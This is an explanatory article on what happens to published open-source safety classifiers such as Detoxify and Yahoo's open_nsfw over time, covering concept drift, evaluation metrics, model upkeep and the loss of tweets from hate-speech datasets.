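# What happens to open-source safety classifiers after they are published: upkeep, adoption and staleness

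## What it means for a published safety classifier to go stale

A safety classifier is a computer model that scores or labels text or images as harmful or acceptable. News sites use such models to catch abusive comments, image hosts to catch nudity, and chatbot operators to catch dangerous requests. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and share only its outputs. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, run it and build it into other software, often for years. Published classifiers include Detoxify, a free comment filter from 2020, and many guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge a chatbot's prompts and replies. A classifier has gone stale when it performs worse than it did at release because slang has changed, new images are circulating, or people have revised their views of what counts as harmful.

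### From labelled examples to a decision

A typical classifier takes in one item, such as a reader's comment, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold above which an item counts as harmful and decides what happens to those items. With a threshold of 0.7, a site might hold a comment that scores 0.72 for a human moderator and immediately publish one that scores 0.68.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The service's scores measure toxicity, which in this field means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is a wider category than hate speech. The scores do not correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it, and reading 0.72 as "72% likely to be harmful"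 is usually wrong. Researchers nonetheless turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts at cut-offs such as 0.7, which they chose study by study and often did not report.

The scores come from training on labelled examples. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) used 256,173 comments that readers had sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The labels were the decisions of professional moderators, who had rejected 16,850 of the comments. The researchers converted each comment into numbers recording how prominently 3,000 frequent words and word pairs occurred in it, and software then searched for the models that best reproduced the moderators' decisions. Such training produces a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the features of a comment raise or lower its score. Large neural networks have millions of weights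 and start from general text instead of a fixed word list, but their safety labels also usually come from people who read items and decided which were harmful, following the instructions in force at the time.

Developers usually publish a safety classifier on a model hub, a site that hosts models for download, the largest of which is Hugging Face. The package contains the weights, code for loading them, and a model card, which describes the training data, intended use, test results and limits. Sometimes it also includes the training data. A classifier has "open weights" if anyone can download and run it, whether or not the data are public. Without the data, an outsider can still train the classifier further on new examples, but cannot retrain it from scratch on the old and new examples together.

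### Two kinds of drift

Write x for an item and y for its correct label, harmful or acceptable. P(x) then describes which items turn up and how often, and P(y|x) describes how likely a given item is to count as harmful. Multiplied together they give the joint distribution of items and labels:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change in this joint distribution over time. Either factor can change, and in real applications both often change together.

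P(x) changes when new words, topics or images appear, which is known as virtual drift or covariate drift. In the German newspaper's comments, "corona" was among the words that first appeared after November 2019, and it appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020 alone. The pandemic also brought new complaints and new targets of abuse.

P(y|x) changes when the correct label for the same item changes. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) gives "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen" as examples of ordinary words that have acquired a derogatory sense while keeping their old one. The remark "what a snowflake" was once almost never an insult and now has a fair chance of being one, but blocking the word would also block weather reports. The paper's lexicon holds 19 such terms with 117 senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. Words can also become less derogatory, as when "wicked" becomes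 praise or a group reclaims a slur for its own use. Justen and colleagues note that a new hate speech law or a manager's decision to tolerate more can change the correct label even if the language stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls this class drift, and other authors call it real drift.

A frozen model that takes only the post as input gives the same post the same score this year as it did five years ago. If the right answer has changed in between, the model must be wrong at one of the two dates.

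It is less obvious why a change in P(x) does damage, since by definition the correct label of each item stays the same. A classifier that had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every possible post would still work, but real classifiers learn it only where they had examples. A filter with a list of 3,000 words ignores any word outside the list. A neural network usually breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments and still returns a score, but its safety training may never have linked those fragments to harm. The operator can lower the threshold to catch more, but this also causes more false alarms. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so a new slur that ranks below a harmless joke will still rank below it.

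Domain shift is a difference between the material a classifier was trained on and the material it is used on. Unlike drift, it can occur without any time passing. Someone who uses a newspaper-comment filter on gaming chat, for example, encounters domain shift even on the day the filter is released. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) writes domain shift in nearly the same notation as drift, as P_S(x, y) ≠ P_T(x, y), where S is the source of the training data and T is the target.

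In practice, the effects of time are hard to separate from the effects of a change in the kind of text. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) gives the example of Twitter, which raised its character limit in late 2017. Tweets from 2018 are therefore longer than earlier ones and mention more people and places. If a model does worse on them, the cause could be their later date or their different length and content.

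### Counting the errors

Recall and precision measure how well a filter performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A filter can keep its recall and still lose most of its precision just because it is used where harmful posts are rarer.

A hypothetical filter flags 90% of harmful posts (its recall) and mistakenly flags 5% of acceptable ones (its false-positive rate). If 10% of a million posts are harmful, it catches 90,000 of the 100,000 harmful posts and wrongly flags 45,000 acceptable ones, so 90,000 of the 135,000 flagged posts, or 67%, are harmful (its precision). If only 1% are harmful, it catches 9,000 and wrongly flags 49,500. Its precision drops to 15%, although its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed.

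| Per million posts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% harmful, recall 90% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 0.87 |
| 1% harmful, recall 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 1% harmful, recall 70% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 49,500 | 12% | 0.59 |
| 0.29% harmful, recall 90% | 2,610 | 290 | 49,855 | 5% | 0.53 |

The third row shows the filter after it has gone stale. Recall has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the filter now misses 3,000 harmful posts, up from 1,000. A moderator who sees only the flagged posts would hardly notice, because the queue has shrunk by only 2,000 out of 58,500.

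The share in the last row comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and the study estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. None of the classifiers tested had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so the scores could still help human reviewers decide which tweets to check first.

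Test sets seldom contain harmful posts in the proportion found on real platforms. Justen and colleagues, for instance, started with a stream of comments of which moderators had rejected about 6.5%, then discarded accepted comments until the two classes were equal in size. In *HateDay*, a study of tweets from a single day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared models by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Average precision was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of tweets. They blame confusion between hateful and merely offensive posts, along with academic datasets that emphasise the wrong target groups. Part of the gap must also come from hate being rarer in the random sample, since a classifier that scored posts at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hate in the sample.

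The last column of the table gives macro F1, the figure that many papers report. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of this value over the classes, here harmful and acceptable. Researchers often choose it because it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro F1 still depends on how common each class is. In the table, it falls by 0.25 when harmful posts become rarer and the filter stays the same, but by only 0.03 when the filter gets worse. Someone who compared results on an old test set and a newer one could easily misread either change. Macro recall, the plain average of recall over the classes, does not have this problem. It is 0.925 in every row except the third, where it drops to 0.825. Opitz also found a second metric called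 macro F1, which is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall over the classes. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same results.

### Upkeep, and the case for leaving a model alone

Measuring staleness requires testing a published classifier again after its release, on newer or different data. The score reported at release is often higher than the classifier would achieve in use. Researchers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test items come from the same months as the training items. Justen and colleagues point out that a filter in use lacks this advantage, because every post it sees is newer than its training data.

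Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish whether a model gets worse over time from whether retraining it would help. They tested the first by training a model on one period and testing it on later ones, and the second by keeping the test period fixed and training on more recent data. Their four English tasks included sorting newspaper articles by section and product reviews by sentiment. Models built on pre-trained language representations did not always deteriorate, although comparable networks that started from random word vectors deteriorated badly. Newer training data helped on every task. Age alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has gone stale. However, they deliberately chose tasks in which the correct label does not depend on time, since a sports article from 1990 is still a sports article. This in effect held P(y|x) constant, which cannot be guaranteed when a classifier has to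 decide whether a text is insulting.

Maintaining a published classifier involves two separate jobs. Software upkeep keeps the code running, for example by adapting it to a new version of a library or repairing a broken download. Model upkeep keeps the classifier's judgements correct. A classifier can receive regular software upkeep but no model upkeep, because a stale model doesn't crash. It might give a slur coined last month a low score, such as 0.04, without showing an error message. Edits to a model's page are poor evidence of model upkeep, because changing the description doesn't change the scores. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports documentation changes in about a quarter of 52,227 models on Hugging Face.

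Keeping a model up to date is expensive. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to running machine learning projects, says that an update needs newly labelled data and a fresh evaluation, and advises teams to weigh the cost of updating against the cost of a stale model's errors. Within one company, both costs may come out of the same budget. With a free published classifier, the developer would pay for the retraining, while the errors affect people the developer may never hear about.

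Even a free update would have drawbacks. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) finds "negative flips", items that the old model judged correctly and the new one gets wrong, after even slight changes to training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports such flips in text classifiers whose overall accuracy had improved. Operators may also have to choose their threshold again, because a threshold of 0.7 may flag a different share of posts under the new weights.

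For researchers, the greater loss is the ability to compare results over time. If someone scores a forum's 2021 posts with one version of a classifier and its 2026 posts with another, and measured toxicity doubles, the forum may have become nastier or the classifier stricter. Perspective API's users faced this problem because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbered versions that users could keep using. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language warranted the retraining, but conclude that it made results from different times incomparable. A frozen model avoids this problem because it always gives identical text the same score. But if the forum's insults have changed since 2021, the frozen model will undercount the newer ones, and the forum may look calmer than it is.

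Version pinning eases the conflict by fixing the exact version of a model, so that the same input always gets the same score. A developer can publish a new version and leave the old one up, and a researcher can run both on the same sample to see how much they disagree. With open weights, anyone who has saved the file can keep the old version permanently. But the developer cannot recall it, and copies embedded in other people's software keep running until those people replace them.

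## 2012 to 2020: the first free filters

The oldest of the widely reused free filters is a list of words, with no trained model. Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs, put its "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2012. Shutterstock used the list to keep such words out of search suggestions and recommendations. A program that uses the list checks whether a text contains any of the entries, without a score or threshold, so it treats a medical question and a catcall the same way if both contain the same word. The list is free, runs on any machine, and can be read in full by anyone. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, still pointed to it in July 2026, with a warning to be cautious about word filters in any language. AI developers also came to use it to clean training data.

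A word list has almost no software that could break, so maintaining it mostly means changing the words. The original list is no longer updated, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor published on Hugging Face by an outside compiler. The new list combines many profanity lists from around the web and has over 50,000 entries in 75 languages. About 13,000 of these are English, many of them spellings invented to get past earlier filters. A separate file contains 51 doubtful words and the reasons for doubt, such as medical or religious use. Much of the list still awaits review by native speakers, so it may produce more false alarms than the original. Programs that copied the original do not automatically receive the new entries.

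### Yahoo's image filter

In September 2016 Yahoo released a neural network that detects pornographic images. Yahoo engineers Jay Mahadeokar and Gerry Pesavento wrote that they knew of no open-source model for this purpose (The Register, 2016), and they asked developers to experiment with theirs and send feedback.

Yahoo's *open_nsfw* (2016), named for "not suitable for work", takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. Yahoo first trained the network to sort ordinary photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public image collection. It then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a narrower task) with images that editors had labelled as pornographic or suitable for work. Yahoo did not release these images because of their content. For speed, the engineers chose a network with half the usual number of filters in each layer, knowing that a larger one could be more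 accurate. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* gives the network's size as 5.9 million parameters, or 24 megabytes.

Yahoo said that a score below 0.2 meant an image was probably safe and one above 0.8 meant it was probably pornographic, but it told developers to collect their own test images, apply their own definition of "safe" and choose a threshold accordingly. It recommended human review for borderline cases. The model did not cover drawings, cartoons or violence, and Yahoo guaranteed no level of accuracy. Its documentation on GitHub contains no test score either, so anyone who wants to measure how much the model's accuracy has declined would have to assemble a set of images from 2016 and test the model on both those and current ones.

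Yahoo's last recorded change to the repository dates from November 2018. The company has since archived it, making it read-only, with 40 issues still open. The code depends on Caffe, a framework most developers have abandoned, so other people have had to port it. In 2017, mdietrichstein extracted the original weights and rewrote the code for Google's TensorFlow framework as *Tensorflow Implementation of Yahoo's Open NSFW Model*, which was last updated in September 2020. *Open-NSFW 2* moved the model to Keras, a newer framework, and its maintainer, bhky, has published 26 releases. Without these ports, few people could still run the model easily. The ports update only the software, though, so what Yahoo's editors considered pornographic in 2016 still determines the scores.

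### Wikipedia's arguments and three contests

For text, the main shortage was labelled examples. When Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon wrote *Ex Machina* (2016), they knew of only four open datasets that might help detect abuse. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw. They extracted 63 million comments, written between 2004 and 2015, from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles.

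They first took a random sample of 37,611 comments and asked crowd workers whether each contained a personal attack. By majority vote, only 0.9% did, too few for training. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the share in the combined set to 11.7%. At least ten people rated each comment, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.45.

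The classifiers in the study used short runs of characters or words. Character runs worked better, probably because people misspell swear words. The best classifier predicted the majority's verdict about as well as three crowd workers pooling their judgements. The researchers published the comments, the ratings and the classifier, which was valuable because most teams in the field had been labelling a few thousand comments of their own. The same project also collected toxicity ratings. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) reports that about ten raters placed each of 160,000 comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

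Jigsaw then ran three contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. In the first, in 2018, entrants built models to apply six labels to Wikipedia comments: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity-based hate. *Toxic Comments Hunter* (2022) reports 159,571 comments for training and 153,164 for testing. According to *DAPI* (2025), 15,294 of the training comments were labelled as toxic and 7,877 as insults, but only 478 as threats.

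The second contest, in 2019, addressed a known fault in Perspective API, Jigsaw's scoring service, which could rate a comment as toxic because it mentioned certain identities. In 2017, users had found that it scored "I am a gay black woman" at 87% for toxicity, according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* People often attack gay, black or Muslim people online, so a model can learn to treat the words for these groups as signs of toxicity. The new contest used data from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and made its archive public. The archive holds around two million comments written by readers of independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Usually ten people rated each comment, and its label was the fraction who considered it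 toxic. For about 450,000 of the comments, raters also marked which identities were mentioned, so that entrants could check their models for this fault.

The third contest, in 2020, asked for models that could judge comments in six other languages after training on English ones.

Jigsaw ranked the entries by AUC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding, but Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, give a simple definition. Pick one harmful comment and one acceptable comment at random. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the harmful one the higher score:

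AUC = P(score of a random harmful comment > score of a random acceptable comment)

A perfect ranking gets an AUC of 1, or 100%, and random scores get 0.5. Borkan and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, computed three more AUCs for each group to measure the identity problem. One uses only comments that mention the group. Another compares acceptable comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and it falls when the classifier scores "I am a gay black woman" as more toxic than real abuse. The last compares toxic comments that mention the group with acceptable comments that don't, and it falls when the classifier misses abuse aimed at the group. The second contest's score combined these three with the overall AUC.

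### Detoxify

The winning entries were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models and are cumbersome to run. In November 2020 Unitary, a content-moderation company, released *Detoxify*, a free software library that is much easier to use. Built by Laura Hanu and colleagues, it scores a comment with a few lines of code. It offers three models, one for each contest. All three start from published language models already trained on large amounts of general text.

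| Model | Starting network | Contest measure | Detoxify | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | mean AUC over six labels | 98.64% | 98.86% |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | AUC combined with identity-group AUCs | 93.74% | 94.73% |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | AUC for toxicity, non-English comments | 92.11% | 95.36% |

The original model returns the six labels of the first contest. The unbiased model has a seventh, because the second contest added sexually explicit language. Unitary also trained it to recognise mentions of nine identities, including "female", "muslim" and "psychiatric or mental illness". Unitary included only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set, so the bias score doesn't cover groups that commenters mentioned less often. Unitary trained the multilingual model on translations of the English comments, and its AUC ranges from 89.18% for Italian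 to 97.19% for Turkish.

These scores can't be compared directly, because each row uses a different measure on different comments. The unbiased model was evaluated on a harder test, so the original model's higher score doesn't show that it is the best of the three.

The contest scored models by AUC, which measures only how well they rank comments, but a site needs a threshold to filter them. At the time, people commonly took a good score to mean a usable filter, and Unitary encouraged this by printing its scores next to the winners' in its documentation. The belief had some basis, since the comments came from real websites, the models had not seen the test comments during training, and several people had rated each comment.

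If a hypothetical filter has an AUC of 98.64%, and its scores for harmful and acceptable comments form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful comments will also flag about 3.3% of the acceptable ones. In a set like the one Wulczyn and colleagues labelled, with 11.7% attacks, 78% of the flagged comments would be attacks. In their random sample, with 0.9% attacks, the figure would be only 20%, although the AUC is the same. A moderator using the filter on comments like those in the random sample would therefore review mostly harmless comments, even if slang had not changed.

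Unitary warned that its models tend to flag any comment containing swearing or insults, whatever the writer's tone or intent, and that this could produce bias against vulnerable minorities. In its blog post, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.70% for toxicity, while the same sentence without "stupid" scored 0.05%. The unbiased model had the same weakness. Its training reduced false alarms on harmless sentences that mention an identity, but a self-deprecating joke containing a rude word can still trigger it. The models did detect some prejudice expressed without swear words; for example, "Women are not as smart as men" scored 91.41%.

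The blog post also contains a more general warning about domain shift. Unitary had tested the models mostly on the contests' own test sets and expected them to behave unpredictably on other text, so a good contest score did not mean a filter was ready to use. This warning is missing from the documentation on GitHub, where a developer in a hurry is more likely to look. Unitary did state there that it intended the library for research, for fine-tuning on carefully built datasets and for helping moderators find harmful content faster, none of which leaves the final decision to the classifier.

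The case for releasing a tool like Detoxify anyway is fairly strong. Most website owners and researchers could not have trained one, and their alternative was often a word list or nothing. Unitary released Detoxify with its code, training recipe and instructions for getting the data, so people could check the work and build on it. Unitary also added smaller versions for weaker computers, which scored less than half a percentage point lower on the contest measures.

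### What Detoxify's updates changed

Detoxify has had far more attention since its release than Yahoo's model has. The table draws on Unitary's *Recent Releases of detoxify* and on the project's files on GitHub and Hugging Face. Some dates are approximate.

| Date | Change | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | First release | Yes |
| January 2021 | Smaller versions | Yes |
| Mid-2021 | Activation function fixed on Hugging Face | No |
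| September 2021 | Unbiased model retrained | Yes |
| October 2021 | Multilingual model retrained | Yes |
| Early 2024 | Copy of the original model in a new file format | No |
| February 2024 | Package version 0.5.2 | No |

Unitary retrained two models in 2021. It added the first contest's comments to the unbiased model's training data, and the model's score rose from 93.64% to 93.74%. The multilingual model gained translations of the second contest's comments and rose from 89.71% to 92.11%. Neither addition brought in more recent comments. Jigsaw had assembled the first contest's data by 2017, the year Civil Comments closed, so even a user who installed the October 2021 update got a model whose examples of abuse were at least four years old. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), a paper from a later Jigsaw contest on how severe toxic comments are, also used the same two datasets.

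The activation function is a stranger case, because the fix changed the scores without touching the weights. For each label, Detoxify's network first produces a raw number z, which can be positive or negative. The activation function then converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. Unitary trained its models with a sigmoid, which treats each label separately:

sigmoid(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ))

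Hugging Face's standard software for running models applied a softmax instead, which makes the scores of all the labels add up to 1:

softmax(zᵢ) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

A comment can be toxic, obscene and an insult at once, so each label should be scored independently. In May 2021 the user pentegroom (2021) asked, in *Mismatched results between your lib vs huggingface*, why the same model gave different results in the library and on Hugging Face. Hanu replied with the example "I will kill you". It scored 0.907 for toxicity and 0.897 for threat with the sigmoid, but 0.514 and 0.458 with the softmax, which makes the scores for all labels add up to 1. A site that blocked comments scoring above 0.7 would have published this one if it used the softmax.

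The softmax could also inflate scores because it makes them add up to 1. Even if every label has a low raw number, the highest can end up with most of the total. pentegroom thought the softmax did better on veiled threats, since "This will not end well for you or your family" scored 0.906 for toxicity with it and 0.029 with the sigmoid. Hanu found the softmax results on harmless sentences arbitrary and advised against using the model that way. She also conceded that Detoxify struggles with subtle threats, which the fix could not help.

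Later in 2021, Hugging Face changed its software to allow the sigmoid. The file history of Unitary's *toxic-bert*, the copy of the original model on Hugging Face, shows a correction to its settings around the same time. Later entries add versions for other software, including one in safetensors, a file format that, unlike the older one, cannot carry hidden code. None of these changes altered how the model classifies text, and the weights in this copy date from early 2021 at the latest.

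The documentation is out of date despite the fixes. In July 2026 the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the Hugging Face copy of the unbiased model, still carried a warning that the hub's models gave different results from the library. It also listed the score from before the September 2021 retraining. Someone reading only the card can't tell which version of the model they will download.

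All three package releases since October 2021 have been software updates, covering offline loading of the models, bug fixes and compatibility with other libraries. The latest, Unitary's *Detoxify* (2024), came out on 1 February 2024 and was still the current version in April 2026. Work on the code has continued in bursts, so a check for recent activity alone would give different results depending on the month. An automated check in August 2025 gave the project 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found one change and no activity on issues in 90 days. The GitHub record of Unitary's *detoxify* (2020), however, shows new code on 5 January 2026, along with 38 open issues, and beam's *unitaryai/detoxify*, a profile on a site that tracks software projects, suggests another change that spring.

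By around January 2025, Unitary had dealt with many of the installation errors and outdated dependencies that users reported, according to Ecosyste.ms' *unitaryai/detoxify issues and pull requests*. Requests for Dutch and Japanese support were still open, as were a complaint about a false positive and an issue that Hanu herself had opened in 2021, titled "Detoxify doesn't work well on Emojis".

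## From 2018: training and test data that disappear

Unitary could retrain Detoxify in 2021 because Jigsaw had published its contest comments in full. Many hate-speech datasets built from Twitter are harder to reuse because they contain only each tweet's ID number and a label such as "racism" or "neither". Anyone who wants the text has to request it from Twitter, which supplies only the tweets that are still online. Around 2018, researchers began to report how many tweets were missing.

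### Why the lists contain no text

Zubiaga's *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) quotes Twitter's rule that anyone passing its content to third parties could distribute only "Tweet IDs and/or User IDs". People could, however, share up to 50,000 full tweets a day by non-automated means, and some small datasets circulated that way. In May 2017, Twitter confirmed that academics could share unlimited identifiers for non-commercial research, according to GWU Libraries' *Implications of changes in Twitter's Developer Policy* (2017).

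Privacy was the other reason for sharing only tweet identifiers. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021) does this to avoid exposing posts by people who have since deleted their accounts or made them private. Researchers who use the identifiers to make a new copy of the dataset therefore cannot retrieve tweets that users or the platform have removed, including abusive ones.

Researchers call recovering the text "rehydration". They send the identifiers to Twitter's API, the interface through which programs request data, and it returns the text and current details of each tweet that is still available. They then match the texts to the published labels. Tweets go missing when users delete them, close their accounts or make their accounts private, or when Twitter removes the tweets or suspends the users. Private tweets may come back if the user makes the account public again.

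*A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) looked up 127,491 tweet identifiers from three datasets about abuse and sexism and found that 45.6% of the tweets were unavailable. Of the missing tweets, 47% had been deleted or came from deleted accounts, 43% came from suspended users and 10% from private accounts.

### The racism class that shrank to 12 tweets

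The best-documented case is a dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. It was popular because it was free and labelled by hand, and because it separated racism from sexism. Several teams have since tried to retrieve its tweets from their IDs.

| Attempt | Tweets | Racism | Sexism | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, 2016 | 16,907 | 1,970 | 3,378 | 11,559 |
| Klubička and Fernández, May 2017 | 16,172 | 1,942 | 3,126 | 11,104 |
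| Bodapati and colleagues, published 2019 | 11,170 | 17 | 2,914 | 8,239 |
| Evans and colleagues, published 2024 | 10,370 | 12 | not given | not given |

Klubička and Fernández (2018) lost so little data in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* that they expected no serious effect. But Bodapati, Gella and colleagues (2019) could retrieve less than 1% of the racist tweets for *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*.

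The collapse was sudden because very few people had written those tweets. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) used an earlier retrieval with 1,939 racist tweets and traced all of them to five of the dataset's 1,875 authors. Evans and colleagues found that 1,920 of the missing racist tweets came from suspended users, so a handful of suspensions probably wiped out the class. The class had never been a good sample of racism either, because a classifier could do well on it by learning the habits of five people.

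The sexist tweets came from 527 authors and lasted much better. By 2019 their number had fallen by 14%, compared with 29% for the "neither" class, so abusive tweets do not always disappear first. Suspending a user also removes that person's harmless tweets, so the losses in each class depend largely on which accounts Twitter acts against.

Evans and colleagues dropped the racism label and used the rest as a dataset about sexism. They also had to discard half of another dataset, on "benevolent" sexism, meaning condescension that sounds like praise. Of its 7,210 tweets, 2,411 were still available, but most were retweets, and only 631 had distinct text.

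### Is the loss random?

If tweets disappeared at random, a rehydrated dataset would be smaller but otherwise much like the original. Zubiaga found some support for this. Between 2012 and 2016, he collected 30 datasets of tweets about events such as elections, disasters and the Super Bowl as they happened. In May 2016 he requested all 147 million tweets again by identifier and got 81.4% back, though the share was below 70% for some of the oldest datasets.

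He then compared how often each word occurred in the original and recollected tweets, using Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. He found no significant difference in any period. Word use in the recollected tweets was also almost identical to that in random samples of the same size. Details such as follower counts had changed substantially, but a text-only classifier doesn't use them.

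This is reassuring for someone studying how people talked about a hurricane, but it is weaker evidence about abuse, because abusive tweets are a small part of such collections. If 1% of the tweets about an election were abusive and all of them vanished, the overall word counts would barely change.

Later studies looked at more contentious material. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, used the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of Twitter, which was saved live, so it includes tweets that later disappeared. In October 2021 he tried to re-collect the tweets on selected topics and recovered 70% of those about the iPhone but only 15% of those about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended in large numbers. He recovered 61% of a random sample from 2020. In a separate dataset about immigration, 46% of the tweets portraying immigrants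 as a threat were still available, compared with about 65% of those portraying them as heroes or victims.

Elmas also used Perspective API to flag probable hate speech. On most controversial topics, flagged tweets survived about as often as the rest. On some uncontroversial topics, they survived less often. For example, 56% of flagged iPhone tweets survived, against 69% of all iPhone tweets. In the QAnon data, the share of flagged tweets rose, perhaps because the believers had gone and their angry critics remained. The classifier confuses rudeness with hate, so these results don't establish what happened to tweets that people would label hateful.

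The dataset of Founta and colleagues is more useful for that. It contains about 100,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) dates the tweets to ten days in spring 2017. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) tried to retrieve them in August and September 2019. They recovered 12,357 of 31,985 abusive tweets (39%) and 55% of the others, so the abusive share of the dataset fell from 32% to 25%.

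Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, found a wider gap between whole datasets. In May 2023 he checked up to 10,000 tweets from each of 16 political science datasets. On average, 78% of tweets were still available in the datasets on ordinary topics, but only 36% in those about hate, violence, terrorism, disinformation or bots. The two groups had the same average year of publication, so age doesn't explain the difference.

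Küpfer then repeated part of a study of violent political tweets from the 2020 US election. Only 35,552 of its 215,923 tweets remained, and account suspensions explained just over half of the losses. Using the same test as Zubiaga, he found that the words and hashtags now differed significantly from the original. One of the study's main findings, that violent tweets targeted women politicians more, no longer held. He tried again three times after Elon Musk bought Twitter, expecting reinstated accounts to bring tweets back, but the share of tweets still available hardly changed.

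There is fairly strong evidence that the datasets that matter for safety classifiers do not lose text at random. The surviving text can still represent a broad topic well, but it isn't safe to assume the same for the abusive class without checking.

### What the loss does to retraining and re-testing

Someone with a saved copy of the original text can still retrain an old classifier on its own data, or test it again. Everyone else has to use whatever text is still available. Even the small losses of 2017 left some doubt about why a replication scored lower than the original. Klubička and Fernández rebuilt Waseem and Hovy's classifier and got an F1 of 0.71, compared with the original 0.74. They blamed missing tweets and details missing from the original paper, but couldn't separate the two effects. After the later losses, Evans and colleagues considered any comparison with published results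 on this dataset invalid.

When tweets disappear from a test set, an unchanged classifier can look stale. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a filter's precision would fall from 89% on Founta and colleagues' original mix of classes to 86% on what was left in 2019. That drop is small and easy to correct if the original class sizes are known, but it is harder to correct for which abusive tweets are left. Moderators probably removed blatant abuse more often, leaving coded or ambiguous tweets that are harder to classify. A lower score on the remaining tweets could therefore come from drift, a harder test, or both.

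The decay also starts early. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) introduced a dataset of tweets and estimated that about a quarter of them were already inaccessible.

### Access after 2023

For a while, researchers could easily retrieve the surviving tweets. In January 2021, Twitter introduced academic access to the full history of tweets, which Küpfer (2022) describes in *Collection, Management, and Analysis of Twitter Data*. Twitter suspended this access in June 2023, shortly before renaming itself X. According to Küpfer, the remaining option cost $5,000 a month, more than most researchers could afford. Some researchers cancelled projects already under way.

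X has since changed its prices again. It used to offer flat plans at $200 and $5,000, but developers now pay for what they read, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). OpenTweet's *Is the X API free in 2026?* (2026) gives the price as about $0.005 for each post returned, and Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, found it unchanged in October. X caps pay-per-use access at three million posts a month.

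At that rate, the 10,370 tweets that Evans and colleagues recovered from Waseem and Hovy's list would cost about $52, and the 53,857 they found from Founta and colleagues' list about $270. Cost is no longer the main obstacle to rehydrating an old abuse dataset of that size. But the 120 million tweets that Zubiaga recovered would cost about $600,000 and take more than three years to retrieve under the monthly cap.

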